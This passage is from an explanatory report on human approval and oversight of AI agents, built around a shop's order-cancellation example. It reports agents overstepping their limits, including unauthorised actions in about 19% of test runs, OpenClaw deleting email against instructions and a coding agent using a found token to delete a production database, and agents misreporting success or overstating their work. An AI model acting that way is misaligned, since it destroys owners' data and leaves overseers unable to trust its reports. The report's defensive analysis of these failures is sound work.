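Some of this success was also due to the agent. Working alone, Operator avoided the manipulation on 11 of the sites and stopped to ask the user on the other five. Those five included the three where supervised participants did worst. Participants avoided an unnecessary account registration in 25% of cases, hidden information in 33% and forced disclosure of personal data in 50%.

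Supervision also narrowed people's attention. When supervising the agent, they reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked and missed tricks elsewhere on the page. Eight of the 22 participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, and often missed what it did. Thirteen had to guess the reasons for its choices. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so each percentage is a rough estimate.

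### When asking pays

Each request costs the reviewer time, so it should prevent enough loss to be worth it. In the simplest case, asking pays when

*p* × *L* × *c* > *k*

where *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *L* is the loss if it goes ahead, *c* is the reviewer's catch rate (the share of harmful requests they refuse) and *k* is the cost of asking.

The shop's figures in this example are invented, but the catch rates come from Anthropic's experiment. Suppose one proposed cancellation in 100 is a mistake, each mistake costs £60, and the owner spends 20 seconds on each request. At £18 an hour, her time costs 10p per request. With a catch rate of 17%, each request prevents an average loss of 0.01 × £60 × 0.17, or 10.2p, slightly more than it costs. At 5%, it prevents an average loss of only 3p. The lower catch rate alone raises the smallest loss worth asking about from about £59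 to £200.

The catch rate depends partly on how many other requests the owner has answered, so extra prompts can make important ones less valuable. Suppose the agent sends ten important requests in a day, each with a 1% chance of losing £600. The owner then asks to approve 50 minor actions as well, each with a 1% chance of losing £6, and these happen to come first.

| | Ten important requests only | 50 minor requests first |
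|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented on important requests | £10.20 | £3.00 |
| Loss prevented on minor requests | none | £0.51 at most |
| Cost of the owner's time | £1.00 | £6.00 |
| Overall | £9.20 saved | £2.49 lost |

The owner now reviews six times as many actions but prevents about a third as much loss. Each minor prompt costs 10p of her time and reduces the protection on important requests by about 14p, while preventing about 1p of loss. It makes sense to put the important requests first in the queue, because they would then keep the higher catch rate.

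The catch rates come from programmers in a test environment, and an owner with her own money at stake might do better. The formula also leaves out wrong refusals and the delay while the agent waits. But it shows why adding a prompt may do harm even if the prompt seems harmless on its own.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reached a similar result by simulation. A program scored 125 actions for risk and sent those above a threshold to a reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. When the reviewer received all the actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. This fell to 42% when the program sent only the riskiest 64% of actions. A reviewer whose reliability started to fall after 50 requests did better, but also let fewer dangerous actions through when it received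 72% of the actions instead of all of them.

Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it isn't evidence that they do. The simulation also starts with a perfect reviewer, while Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. So the best number of requests to send real people is unknown, but it's probably well below the maximum.

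### Remedies and the evidence for them

Sending fewer requests has the best support, from Anthropic's experiment and from the cost calculation. Its benefit is limited, though, because even a fresh reviewer would miss most dangerous commands if the testers' early catch rate is typical. In Yan's experiment, the people who wrote their own rules saw fewer prompts but did not answer them any better. Each removed request also leaves an action that nobody reviews, so the owner should remove requests only for actions where a mistake would do little harm or that software can check or refuse. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even when its automated reviewer is running.

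Reviewing a whole plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people working with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. When people could edit the plan and step in during execution, they often repaired poor plans, and the agent did better. But plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Being involved also raised their mental workload, lowered their confidence in their decisions and, in some tasks, made the plan worse.

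So reviewing a plan seems to be a good way to correct the agent's direction but a poor way to find hidden errors. It also can't replace approval of dangerous steps, since agents often depart from the plans they declare.

Checks at a few points during the task may be a useful compromise. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that places these checks to minimise the expected time for the whole task, including the time to find and correct a mistake and redo the later steps. In a test with 48 people, this cut the average time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. The study measured how quickly people could repair mistakes, so it supports such checks where repair is possible. An irreversible action needs a check immediately beforehand, even if another schedule would be more efficient.

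A forced delay, such as an approve button that stays inactive for ten seconds, is meant to keep people from approving by reflex. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which deliberate slowdowns encouraged people to reflect and rely less on automation. The paper's own interviews suggest that waiting can also lead people to turn their attention elsewhere. Of 12 daily users of AI agents, 11 switched to other work while an agent was running, and seven turned to their phones or social media. Those waits lasted up to several minutes, so ten seconds might not have the same effect, but a person who faces fifty delays a day would have a strong reason to look away.

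More time also doesn't guarantee that people think harder about a request. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median time before a reviewer responded rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests sat in a queue, and reviewers left fewer comments. Volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues were slightly faster with the consequences screen than with the full log, without making more mistakes. A delay is therefore easiest to justify when the action is rare and irreversible and the screen gives the person something worth reading.

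The remaining option is to plant fake requests that a careful reviewer should refuse. The harness discards them even if the reviewer approves them. Anthropic's experiment shows that this works as a measurement, since one planted command per person revealed how well people judged requests, which the 97% approval rate couldn't. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes software that flags low-quality approvals, and Yu and colleagues suggest auditing reviewers who approve many requests in a row. But if only one request in 100 is bad, even a careful reviewer will have long runs of approvals. Planted requests avoid this problem because the right answer is known in advance.

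None of these studies tested whether planted cases make people more attentive. The higher catch rates where bad requests were common suggest that they might, but those studies differed from Anthropic's in many other ways. People might also learn to recognise the fakes. A small business would also need a long time to measure its catch rate. With ten real requests a week and one planted case for every twenty real ones, the shop's owner would need about 40 weeks to see 20 planted cases. She would catch three or four at a rate of 17% and one at a rate of 5%, a difference barely large enough to tell the two rates apart.

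## How an approved action is carried out

Even a good decision by the owner protects the shop only if the software follows it. The software must cancel order 1042 after she approves, leave order 1063 alone after she refuses, and change neither before she answers. Telling the agent to behave this way doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Why the gate sits outside the model

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent began deleting messages anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer, as Ahmed recounts in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*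 (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also reports that repeated commands to stop had no effect.

Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she reported that the agent lost her instruction in the process. She wasn't sure this was the whole explanation, because she had tried to delete every instruction to be proactive but thought she might have missed one.

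In either case, the only safeguard was a sentence in the model's input. A harness rule that held every deletion for approval would have survived compaction, which shortens the model's input but doesn't change the harness's settings. The harness also needs to enforce stop commands, because a stop command sent as a chat message works only if the model acts on it.

Agents also go beyond their instructions when nothing has dropped out of memory. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when no software prevents it in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases. For each task, they listed actions the user had not authorised, such as posting on a forum from the user's account when the user had only asked the agent to consult the forum. The agent could always finish the task without these actions. It could also ask a simulated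 user for permission, and the user would refuse.

Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs across four models and three harnesses. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. It was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). Completing the task did not mean that an agent had stayed within its authority, since 19.1% of completed runs included an unauthorised action.

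Agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The difference remained after adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. But the agents chose when to ask, so greater caution may explain both the questions and the lower rate of violations. Because agents still went too far in about one in seven runs in which they asked, their own judgment about when to ask is a weak safeguard.

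Zhang and colleagues built the tasks from known failures and added pressures to overstep, so the 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday use. They also counted only the actions on their lists, so they may have missed others. Still, the models were recent and their instructions were clearly visible to them, so the results are a good reason to put the gate in software that works the same way however the model interprets its instructions.

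### A controlled interface

Such a gate is useful only if the agent has no other way to act. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a system that tries to ensure this for any kind of agent.

The agent should hold no passwords or access tokens of its own. Fatmi suggests that the software issue a credential only after the gate has permitted an action, and limit it to that action. For the kettle, this would be a token that can only cancel order 1042. If the order system doesn't offer such narrow tokens, the harness can make the call itself, using the shop's password, which it keeps where the agent can't read it.

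The tools should also be typed, meaning that each accepts only named arguments of a fixed kind, such as an order number and an amount in pounds. Software can then check the amount in a cancellation against the price of the kettle. This is much harder if a tool accepts any shell command or web request, because the same cancellation could be written in many ways.

Faramesh converts each call to a standard record of who is acting, what they are acting on, and the operation and arguments. In Fatmi's example, a sentence asking to deploy a payments service to production and two differently worded tool calls for the same deployment all produce the same record, so the gate treats them alike. But a developer has to specify which wordings are equivalent, and if they miss one, the same action could produce two different records.

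Every call then goes to a single gate, which permits it, denies it, or defers it if it needs a person's approval. The call doesn't run if a rule is missing, the gate crashes, or an answer doesn't arrive in time. The tool separately rejects any call without a signed permit for that exact action.

Fatmi tested this on one computer. None of 10,000 direct calls to a tool succeeded without a permit, nor did any of 10,000 calls through a different software library. The gate's decision took a median of about 2 milliseconds, far less time than a person needs to answer. However, Fatmi reports that 99.93% of execution attempts were properly covered in normal operation. By the paper's definition, this would mean that about seven in 10,000 ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced, but this is hard to reconcile with the finding that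 no direct or library calls succeeded without a permit.

A larger limitation is that the test tool was built to require permits. Fatmi's guarantees depend on every route to a real system having the same check, and real deployments can easily leave some routes unchecked.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database records that the agent was supposed to be working in a staging environment, a separate copy for trying out changes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the deletion also removed the backups stored with the database.

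The agent sent the command directly to Railway, the company that hosted the database, using an access token it had found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, had created the token only to add and remove web domains. In a statement quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, Crane complains that Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete databases. Railway's account, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, largely agrees. The token had the widest access available, and Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make narrower options obvious.

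Railway already had a safeguard against this mistake, but only in its dashboard, where anyone who deleted a database had 48 hours to reverse it. The same deletion sent by a program took effect at once. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to deletions sent by programs.

The shop could have the same weakness even if its gate worked perfectly. Suppose the script that prints the warehouse's labels contains the order system's password, and the agent can read it. If its call for the kettle fails, the agent might use the password to cancel the order directly. The owner would receive no request, and the harness's log would contain no cancellation. Testing the gate would not reveal the problem, because the cancellation would bypass it.

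Removing the password from the file closes that route, and limiting the agent's network access to the harness closes many others. The check is most dependable in the order system itself, where it also covers routes that everyone has forgotten. If a small shop cannot change its order system, a delay before cancellations become final would still help, whichever route the agent took. That delay does not protect against other actions, such as payments to strangers, which the shop may be unable to recover.

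### Binding the approval to the action

Even if the harness is the only route to the order system, it still has to run the same action the owner approved, while the conditions under which she approved it still hold. The agent read the order list at 3.40 pm, and the owner answered at 4.10 pm. In between, a fault could have changed the amount, the customer could have cancelled the order herself, or the warehouse could have started packing early.

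Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, set out detailed requirements for closing this gap. In their scheme, software turns a positive decision into a grant, which is permission to carry out one exact action once. Their example is an agent that wants to transfer 7,500 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, to a recipient called Alice. With the kettle added, the steps are:

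1. Fix the exact arguments. The transfer's recipient, amount, network and maximum fee must all have values before the decision. For the kettle, the action is to cancel order 1042 and refund £40 to the original card. Software puts these values in a standard format and computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if any value changes.
2. Tie the approval to that fingerprint and to the state of the system. The transfer's grant also records the version of the rules, the evidence and the account balance. The kettle's grant would record that order 1042 is open, unpacked and not yet refunded.
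3. Set an expiry. A grant can't outlast the evidence behind it. The owner's approval might lapse at a quarter to five, before packing starts.
4. Check everything again at the moment of acting.
5. Mark the grant as used, so that a repeated call can't refund the customer twice.

In simplified form, the software may carry out action *x*′ at time *t* with grant *g*, issued for action *x*, only if

id(*x*′) = id(*x*) ∧ *t*₁ ≤ *t* ≤ *t*₂ ∧ state(*g*) = issued ∧ C(*t*)

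Here id is the fingerprint, the grant is valid from *t*₁ to *t*₂, and ∧ means "and". C(*t*) means that the rules and recorded conditions are unchanged and the evidence is still valid. If a fault replaces Alice with Bob, the fingerprints differ and the transfer fails. The transfer also fails if the grant has been used, has expired or has been withdrawn, because the grant's state is no longer "issued".

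The last two steps are harder than they look because the order can change between them. The warehouse could pack the kettle after the harness checks that order 1042 is still unpacked but before it sends the cancellation. Wu and colleagues therefore require the check, the use of the grant and the action to happen as one indivisible step. An order system can support this with a conditional command, such as "cancel order 1042 if nothing has changed since version 7". Without such a command, the harness can shorten the gap but can't remove it.

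It also has to choose when to mark the grant as used. If it marks the grant before sending the refund and then crashes, the customer may get nothing. If it waits until after sending the refund, a crash between the two steps may lead to a second refund. For money, marking the grant first seems safer, provided that someone follows up on any refunds that haven't been confirmed.

Wu and colleagues built a small prototype for transfers. It gave the expected result in all 49 checks of decisions, changes and expiry. When 32 requests tried to use the same grant at once, exactly one succeeded in each of 100 trials. The grants existed only in one program's memory and no real money moved, so the tests show that the rules work together but don't show whether a bank's or a shop's system would meet them.

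Someone also has to decide which conditions the grant records. If the grant to cancel order 1042 recorded the whole order list, any new order would invalidate it, and the owner would have to approve the same cancellation repeatedly on a busy afternoon. If it recorded only order 1042, it would miss a change to the earlier kettle order that makes the cancellation wrong. A reasonable choice is to record the facts the owner relied on, here both kettle orders.

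### Checking again before acting

Telling the agent to recheck the order may not be enough. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle a value that changes after they have read it. In one task, an agent had to book a clinic appointment, and the location changed while it was filling in the booking form. Without help, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 2 when given a reminder to check the original page, with a link, and in 15 when the form displayed the current location.

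In an insurance task, Opus 5 rechecked the policy without being prompted and succeeded in all 10 attempts, while Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 1 of 10. When the current policy was displayed, Sonnet 5 succeeded in 9 of 10, although this improvement wasn't statistically reliable after correction for all the study's tests. The samples were small and the task didn't involve approvals, but the results suggest that whether an agent notices a change varies with the model and the task. Software should therefore fetch the current values and compare them with those in the grant.

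Faramesh builds this recheck into the approval. When the owner approves a held call, the software adds her approval to the facts about the current situation and puts the proposal through the gate again. The call runs only if the gate now permits it. A simple harness, by contrast, releases the call as soon as she approves it.

Suppose the kettle customer rings at five past four, and a colleague cancels order 1042 by hand and refunds her. Five minutes later the owner, who hasn't heard about the call, approves the agent's request. The simple harness might send a second £40. The fresh check finds that the order is already cancelled, and denies the request if the shop's rules allow this refund only for open orders.

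This also prevents a hurried approval from overriding a ban, because the shop's other rules still apply after the owner says yes. But her approval may then have no effect. If the interface shows only "approved", she will reasonably assume that the agent has cancelled the order, so the harness needs to notify her when the later check has blocked the cancellation.

### Two duties after a decision

An action can run when it shouldn't, and an approved action can fail to run. The audit *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) tested for both faults and named the duty that each one violates.

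Refusal safety means that nothing the person has refused happens after the refusal. An action violates it even if the agent later reverses the action. For example, if the person refused to cancel the lamp order, the harness would violate refusal safety by cancelling it, even if it restored the order a minute later.

Authorization completeness means that everything the person has approved gets done within a set limit, provided that it's still possible and its conditions still hold. Deng and colleagues define the work still outstanding at any point as

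P(τ) = A<sub>latest</sub>(τ) \ done(τ)

where τ is the record of events so far, A<sub>latest</sub> is the set of actions authorised by the person's latest decision, and done is the set that the system has verifiably completed. The backslash means "except for". After the owner's answer in the shop, A<sub>latest</sub> contains only the kettle cancellation. It stays in P until the order system shows order 1042 as cancelled. The lamp never enters P, but a separate list of refused actions has to keep it protected.

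The word "latest" matters because people change their minds. If the owner withdraws her approval at a quarter past four, the kettle cancellation is no longer in P, and the harness must treat it as refused.

A system can trivially complete every approved action or prevent every refused one while failing at the other. In 100 test cases, a program that did nothing prevented every refused action but completed no approved ones, while a program that did everything completed all the approved actions and all the refused ones. Deng and colleagues therefore ran each case twice, once with an approval and once with a refusal. They checked the resulting records instead of asking a language model to judge them. The table gives the main results.

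| Test | Approved actions completed | Refused actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, 100 retail cases each | 293 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| CrewAI, after a pause | 336 of 672 | 0 of 672 |
| Google ADK, two approvals in one reply | 9 of 18 | Nothing refused in this test |
| Public n8n workflows | 59 of 59, by selection | 4 of 59 |

The top row covers the model's part of the job, issuing the right calls after it learns of a decision. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed all 100 approvals, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 97 and GPT-6.1-Sol 96. In five of the seven unfinished cases, the model asked again about something the person had already approved, though one of these questions was arguably justified because the model had disclosed a price difference. In another case, a model confused the address on a customer's profile with the one on an order.

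The models left 68 of 3,300 further approvals unfinished. On a matched set of tasks, a message restating exactly which actions the person had approved raised GPT-6.1-Sol's completions from 142 to 150 out of 150. But the improvement came from only three tasks, and the same message didn't clearly help Claude Haiku 5.5.

No model carried out a refused action, compared with the 19.2% that Zhang and colleagues found, though the studies used different models and tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable. One likely reason for the difference is that Deng's models received an explicit refusal of a specific action, while Zhang's agents had to work out the limits of a general instruction. If so, a separate proposal for each cancellation helps the model as well as the owner.

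### Where the software lost decisions

Most of the failures in the audit came from ordinary software around the models. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, lost half of the approved actions after a pause. The affected workflows had parallel branches or a step that chose between routes. CrewAI had saved the person's approval and all the data, but when it resumed, its scheduler no longer listed the approved step as work to do. Deng and colleagues repaired a copy of the code to keep this list, and the repaired copy completed all 672 actions.

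This fault at least leaves things as they were. In the shop, the customer would receive a second kettle and the owner would have a record of an approval that had no effect. The result could be much worse if the approved action were a safety measure, such as cancelling a dangerous delivery.

The failure in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is even closer to the shop's case. In each of three test tasks, the person was asked to approve two order cancellations and approved both. When the approvals arrived separately, the software cancelled both orders. When they arrived together in one reply, it cancelled only one, in every task and with every model. If both of the shop's duplicates had been accidents and the owner had approved both cancellations with one tap, a harness with this fault would have cancelled one order and packed the other.

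Agno, another framework, acted on approvals that were no longer valid. In a set of banking tests, the person approved a transfer on condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. Another authorised payment then used up part of the money, but Agno still made the transfer in all four tests with each of the three models. In the shop, this would be like the owner approving a refund only if the earlier kettle order was still open, and the agent issuing it after the customer had cancelled that order.

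In four tests with each model, the person sent new text withdrawing one transfer and approving another, but Agno carried out the old transfer before it processed the text. So a typed "actually, leave the kettle" may come too late, even if the harness receives it before the cancellation. A withdraw button that directly changes the pending request's state would be safer than a message to the agent.

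Other frameworks did better. The OpenAI Agents SDK and LangGraph completed the valid approval tests that Deng and colleagues ran, and a smaller trial of Mastra found no faults. The problems therefore aren't inherent in pausing an agent for approval.

The last tests used workflows that people had published for n8n, an automation platform. Deng and colleagues selected 100 with an approval path and could make a fair comparison in 59. Four of these carried out the protected action after the person chose "Reject". One sent a response to a customer, one queued a video for production and one published a social media post, all without checking the person's answer. The fourth followed its rejection path, but that path recorded the status as "Approved". Changing the status to "Pending" fixed the error.

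All four workflows would have passed a check for an approval step. A reviewer would have seen a normal request with two buttons, but one of them didn't work.

The audit doesn't show how common these faults are. Deng and colleagues chose cases that seemed likely to expose problems and repeated many of them, so the 672 CrewAI approvals came from only 42 original proposals. For the n8n workflows, the uncertainty range is about 3% to 16%, and that doesn't account for how the workflows were chosen. The results also apply to particular versions of software that developers can repair. Still, they show that software may not act on a decision even when it has saved the decision correctly.

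### Testing the shop's gate

The shop's developer could run similar tests before connecting the agent to real orders. With two fake duplicates in a copy of the order system, the developer would:

- approve both in one reply and confirm that both orders are cancelled;
- approve one, refuse the other and confirm that only the approved one changes;
- restart the harness while a request is waiting, then approve it;
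- mark an order as packed after the approval but before the cancellation;
- withdraw an approval just before the harness acts on it;
- send the same approved call twice and count the refunds.

The developer can check the result of each test in the order system without relying on the agent. The tests take little time and are worth repeating after each update, since a new version of a framework can change how it resumes a paused task. The tests won't reveal a forgotten password in another file, so the developer also has to search for other routes.

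### What binding leaves open

Binding guarantees that the approved action is the one that runs, but not that the approval was wise. If the owner had missed the lamp customer's phone call and approved the cancellation of order 1063, a well-built harness would still have cancelled the sister's present exactly once, before the expiry, with the correct £25 refund. Wu and colleagues say that a valid grant doesn't establish that the instruction captured what the person wanted, that the evidence was true or that the outcome will be good.

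An approval can also miss an action's side effects. When the order system cancels order 1042, it may also email the customer, put the kettle back on sale and withdraw a discount that depended on buying two. The owner can't see any of this from the order number or the refund. Wu and colleagues include a field for an action's declared effects, where a developer could list the email and the discount for the owner to consider. But the developer could list only the effects they knew about, and the order system might have others.

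The problem is greatest for actions that start other programs. For a command like the earlier setup.py example, a fingerprint covers the file's name but not its code. Someone could edit the file after the approval, and the fingerprint would still match. Including the file's contents in the fingerprint would catch the edit, but the person may still be approving code they haven't read.

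## How results are reported and checked

After the owner approves the kettle cancellation, the agent replies, "Order 1042 is cancelled and the customer has her £40 back." The owner can take the agent's word for it, look for the call in the harness's log, or open order 1042 in the order system. These three sources usually agree, but each can be wrong in a different way.

### Three kinds of result report

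The agent's own account of what it did is the easiest record to read, and it can explain why the agent acted. But the model generates this account the same way it generates any other text, so the account can leave things out or say that a cancellation succeeded when the request timed out.

The harness's log contains the call, its arguments and the order system's reply, so it doesn't depend on the model's memory. It can still mislead, because a reply of "accepted" may mean only that the order system has queued the cancellation. The log also omits any action that bypassed the harness, as the PocketOS deletion would have if it had happened in the shop.

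An independent reading is a fresh check of the affected system by a person or program other than the agent. In the shop, this means fetching order 1042 and checking its status. This is the best evidence that the order was cancelled, but it may not show who cancelled it, because the record may look the same if a colleague did it by hand. It also covers only what someone chooses to check, so a reading of the order's status could miss a refund that is stuck at the card company.

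The shop therefore needs both the log and the order record. If a customer complains, the log shows whether the agent made the call and the record shows whether the call worked.

### Progress updates in the Agent Client Protocol

In the Agent Client Protocol, the agent both carries out each tool call and reports on it. The protocol recommends that the agent send the client an update when the model requests a call, then more updates as the call proceeds. The standard statuses are pending, in progress, completed, failed and cancelled. "Pending" can mean either that the call is waiting for approval or that the model is still writing its arguments.

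The last update for the kettle might contain:

```json
{
  "sessionUpdate": "tool_call_update",
  "toolCallId": "kettle-1",
  "status": "completed",
  "rawOutput": { "order": 1042, "result": "cancellation queued" }
}
```

The status describes the tool call, which is complete because the order system replied, but the order is still open. If a client showed only a green tick beside "Cancel order", the owner would probably think the order had been cancelled. Showing the raw output as well would let her see that it is still open.

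All updates to a call change the same stored record. New values replace old ones, and fields that the agent leaves out stay as they were. If the agent reports a failure and later a success, the client must have saved the earlier update to know about the failure. A command's exit status is separate from the status of the tool call, so "completed" doesn't show that the command succeeded. This separation is sensible because some search programs return an error code when they find nothing.

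In version 1 of the protocol, a client such as a code editor could offer to read and write files and run commands for the agent, so it had its own record of what happened. Version 2 removes these functions. In a design note that moved to the preview stage in November 2026, @benbrandt explains that few clients and agents had adopted them and that many agents were moving to their own protected environments. The agent now sends command output for the client to display and can replace that output later. Clients that want to run operations themselves can still offer the agent tools through the Model Context Protocol, as the Agent Client Protocol's guide to version 2 suggests.

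"Agent" here includes the harness, so a well-built agent would copy the order system's reply into the update without involving the model. But the client can't tell whether the agent did this. Ordinary code can also produce a false report, as in the Cursor bug, where the software reported a blocked edit as completed.

### How often agents report success they did not achieve

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five tasks that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within each model's input limit, and nothing stopped the agent from reading them. A file counted as read if the agent had seen one line unique to it, which is a lenient measure.

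Agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 409 of those runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review. In another 213 it didn't mention the gap, and in the remaining 152, about a fifth, it admitted the gap. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

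An approval gate wouldn't catch this error, because the owner never sees duplicates in the orders the agent skipped. The harness's log would show the gap, as the transcripts did for Smyth and colleagues.

Customer-service agents are closer to the shop's case. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 simulated conversations in which agents from eight model families handled airline, retail and telecom requests. A program compared the final database with the correct result. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations, and in 616 of these the agent claimed success in its closing message. Such false claims occurred in about 6% of all conversations, but in 45% of failed airline conversations and 47% of failed retail ones.

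In telecom, only 3% of failures ended with a false claim. The simulated customer there, like the agent, could check the state of the service, which may have discouraged or exposed false claims. But telecom tasks differ from the others in many ways, and Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis.

Other studies find that agents also report false success in different kinds of work. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, found that the agents fabricated success in 26% of failed runs. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested a coding agent on business software and found that it almost always reported success, whether or not the result was right. The software rejected badly formed requests but not bad business decisions.

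These tests used set tasks, and agents could behave differently in ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports, sampled from real conversations between developers and coding agents, against the agents' earlier tool records. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports, or 37%. This measure is broader than false success because it also includes wrong counts and unproven explanations.

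Of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them, about 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Resolving such a problem took a median of three more user messages and nearly six minutes of recorded agent activity. Wrong or unsupported claims that nobody challenged could have caused bigger problems.

In one of these cases, a developer asked an agent to update a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the main project, while the pull request was linked to the contributor's own copy. The developer noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. After another failed attempt, the agent found the mistake, uploaded the work to the right place and confirmed that the pull request had changed. The tests had passed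 and the first upload had succeeded, so a log of successful calls would have supported the false report.

### What reports leave out

An accurate report can still omit what the operator most needs to know. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this on 37 coding tasks in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*. They wrote 4,799 questions about what had happened during the work, such as which attempts had failed and which risks remained, and a language model tried to answer them from different records.

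| What the model could read | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports to the user | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record of the work | 92.7% |

Even in the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the repair, reports still trailed the full record by 35 percentage points at the end. In one case, an agent found that a password change could cause a server error for some users when they returned on another device, but its progress reports didn't mention this.

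A report that answered every question about a repair would be too long, but the gap was about as large when Xu and colleagues had two models pick out the questions that mattered for supervision. In more than half of the missing cases, the report mentioned the event but gave too little detail to be useful. In the shop, for example, the agent might report, "There was a problem with one refund." "The £40 refund timed out at 4.12 pm and I have not confirmed it" is hardly longer and gives the owner enough detail to act.

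When asked directly, the agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly. An operator can therefore get much of the missing information by asking, but has to know there is something to ask about. A few standing questions would help, such as "What failed, what did you assume, and what have you not checked?"

### Reading the target again

The most direct way to check a claimed result is to read the affected system again after the action. For the kettle, the harness would:

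1. save the relevant order records before the call;
2. make the approved call and log the reply;
3. fetch the same records again, without relying on the agent;
4. check that order 1042 is cancelled, that the order system shows a £40 refund, and that the earlier kettle order and order 1063 are still open;
5. record the result as confirmed, contradicted or not yet known.

The "not yet known" result matters because the order system may need a minute to process its queue. In that case, the harness should read the record again rather than repeat the call and risk a second refund. If the result is still unclear by a set time, the harness should notify the owner.

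This shows whether the order changed, and not only whether the call returned, provided that the harness reads the right thing. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check result was real, but it was for the older version, which was still running. A check must therefore identify the order or version that the action was meant to change. It also covers only the system it reads, so the order record may show a refund that takes three days to reach the customer's card.

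Using another language model to check an agent's report is less reliable than checking the system directly. Advani had five models judge whether agents had succeeded, and none did much better than chance. They tended to accept confident closing messages, even when given the full task specification. Yang and colleagues had a newer model compare each claim with the agent's records. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% when it was simply asked to find them. But even a perfect comparison would miss errors in the records themselves. For high-stakes work, Advani recommends checking the state of the system directly.

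### Do action traces help people find errors?

Many agents show a trace, a list of their steps with explanations and often screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested whether traces help people find mistakes. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

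In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to compare ticket prices for an aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. The trace looked like a log but was partly the agent's own account of its actions. In the failed pizza order, the agent wrote in the trace that it had added three items to the basket. The participant believed this, but the browser showed two.

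The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a written answer linked its statements to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked answer and 65% with the specification. Each summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But several participants said they accepted wrong answers because the steps seemed reasonable, which points to a real problem with summaries of an agent's process.

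For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that added the specification to the full trace. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked to the supporting step. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with this interface and 35 of 48 with the ordinary trace, which is no meaningful improvement. They found errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the ordinary trace.

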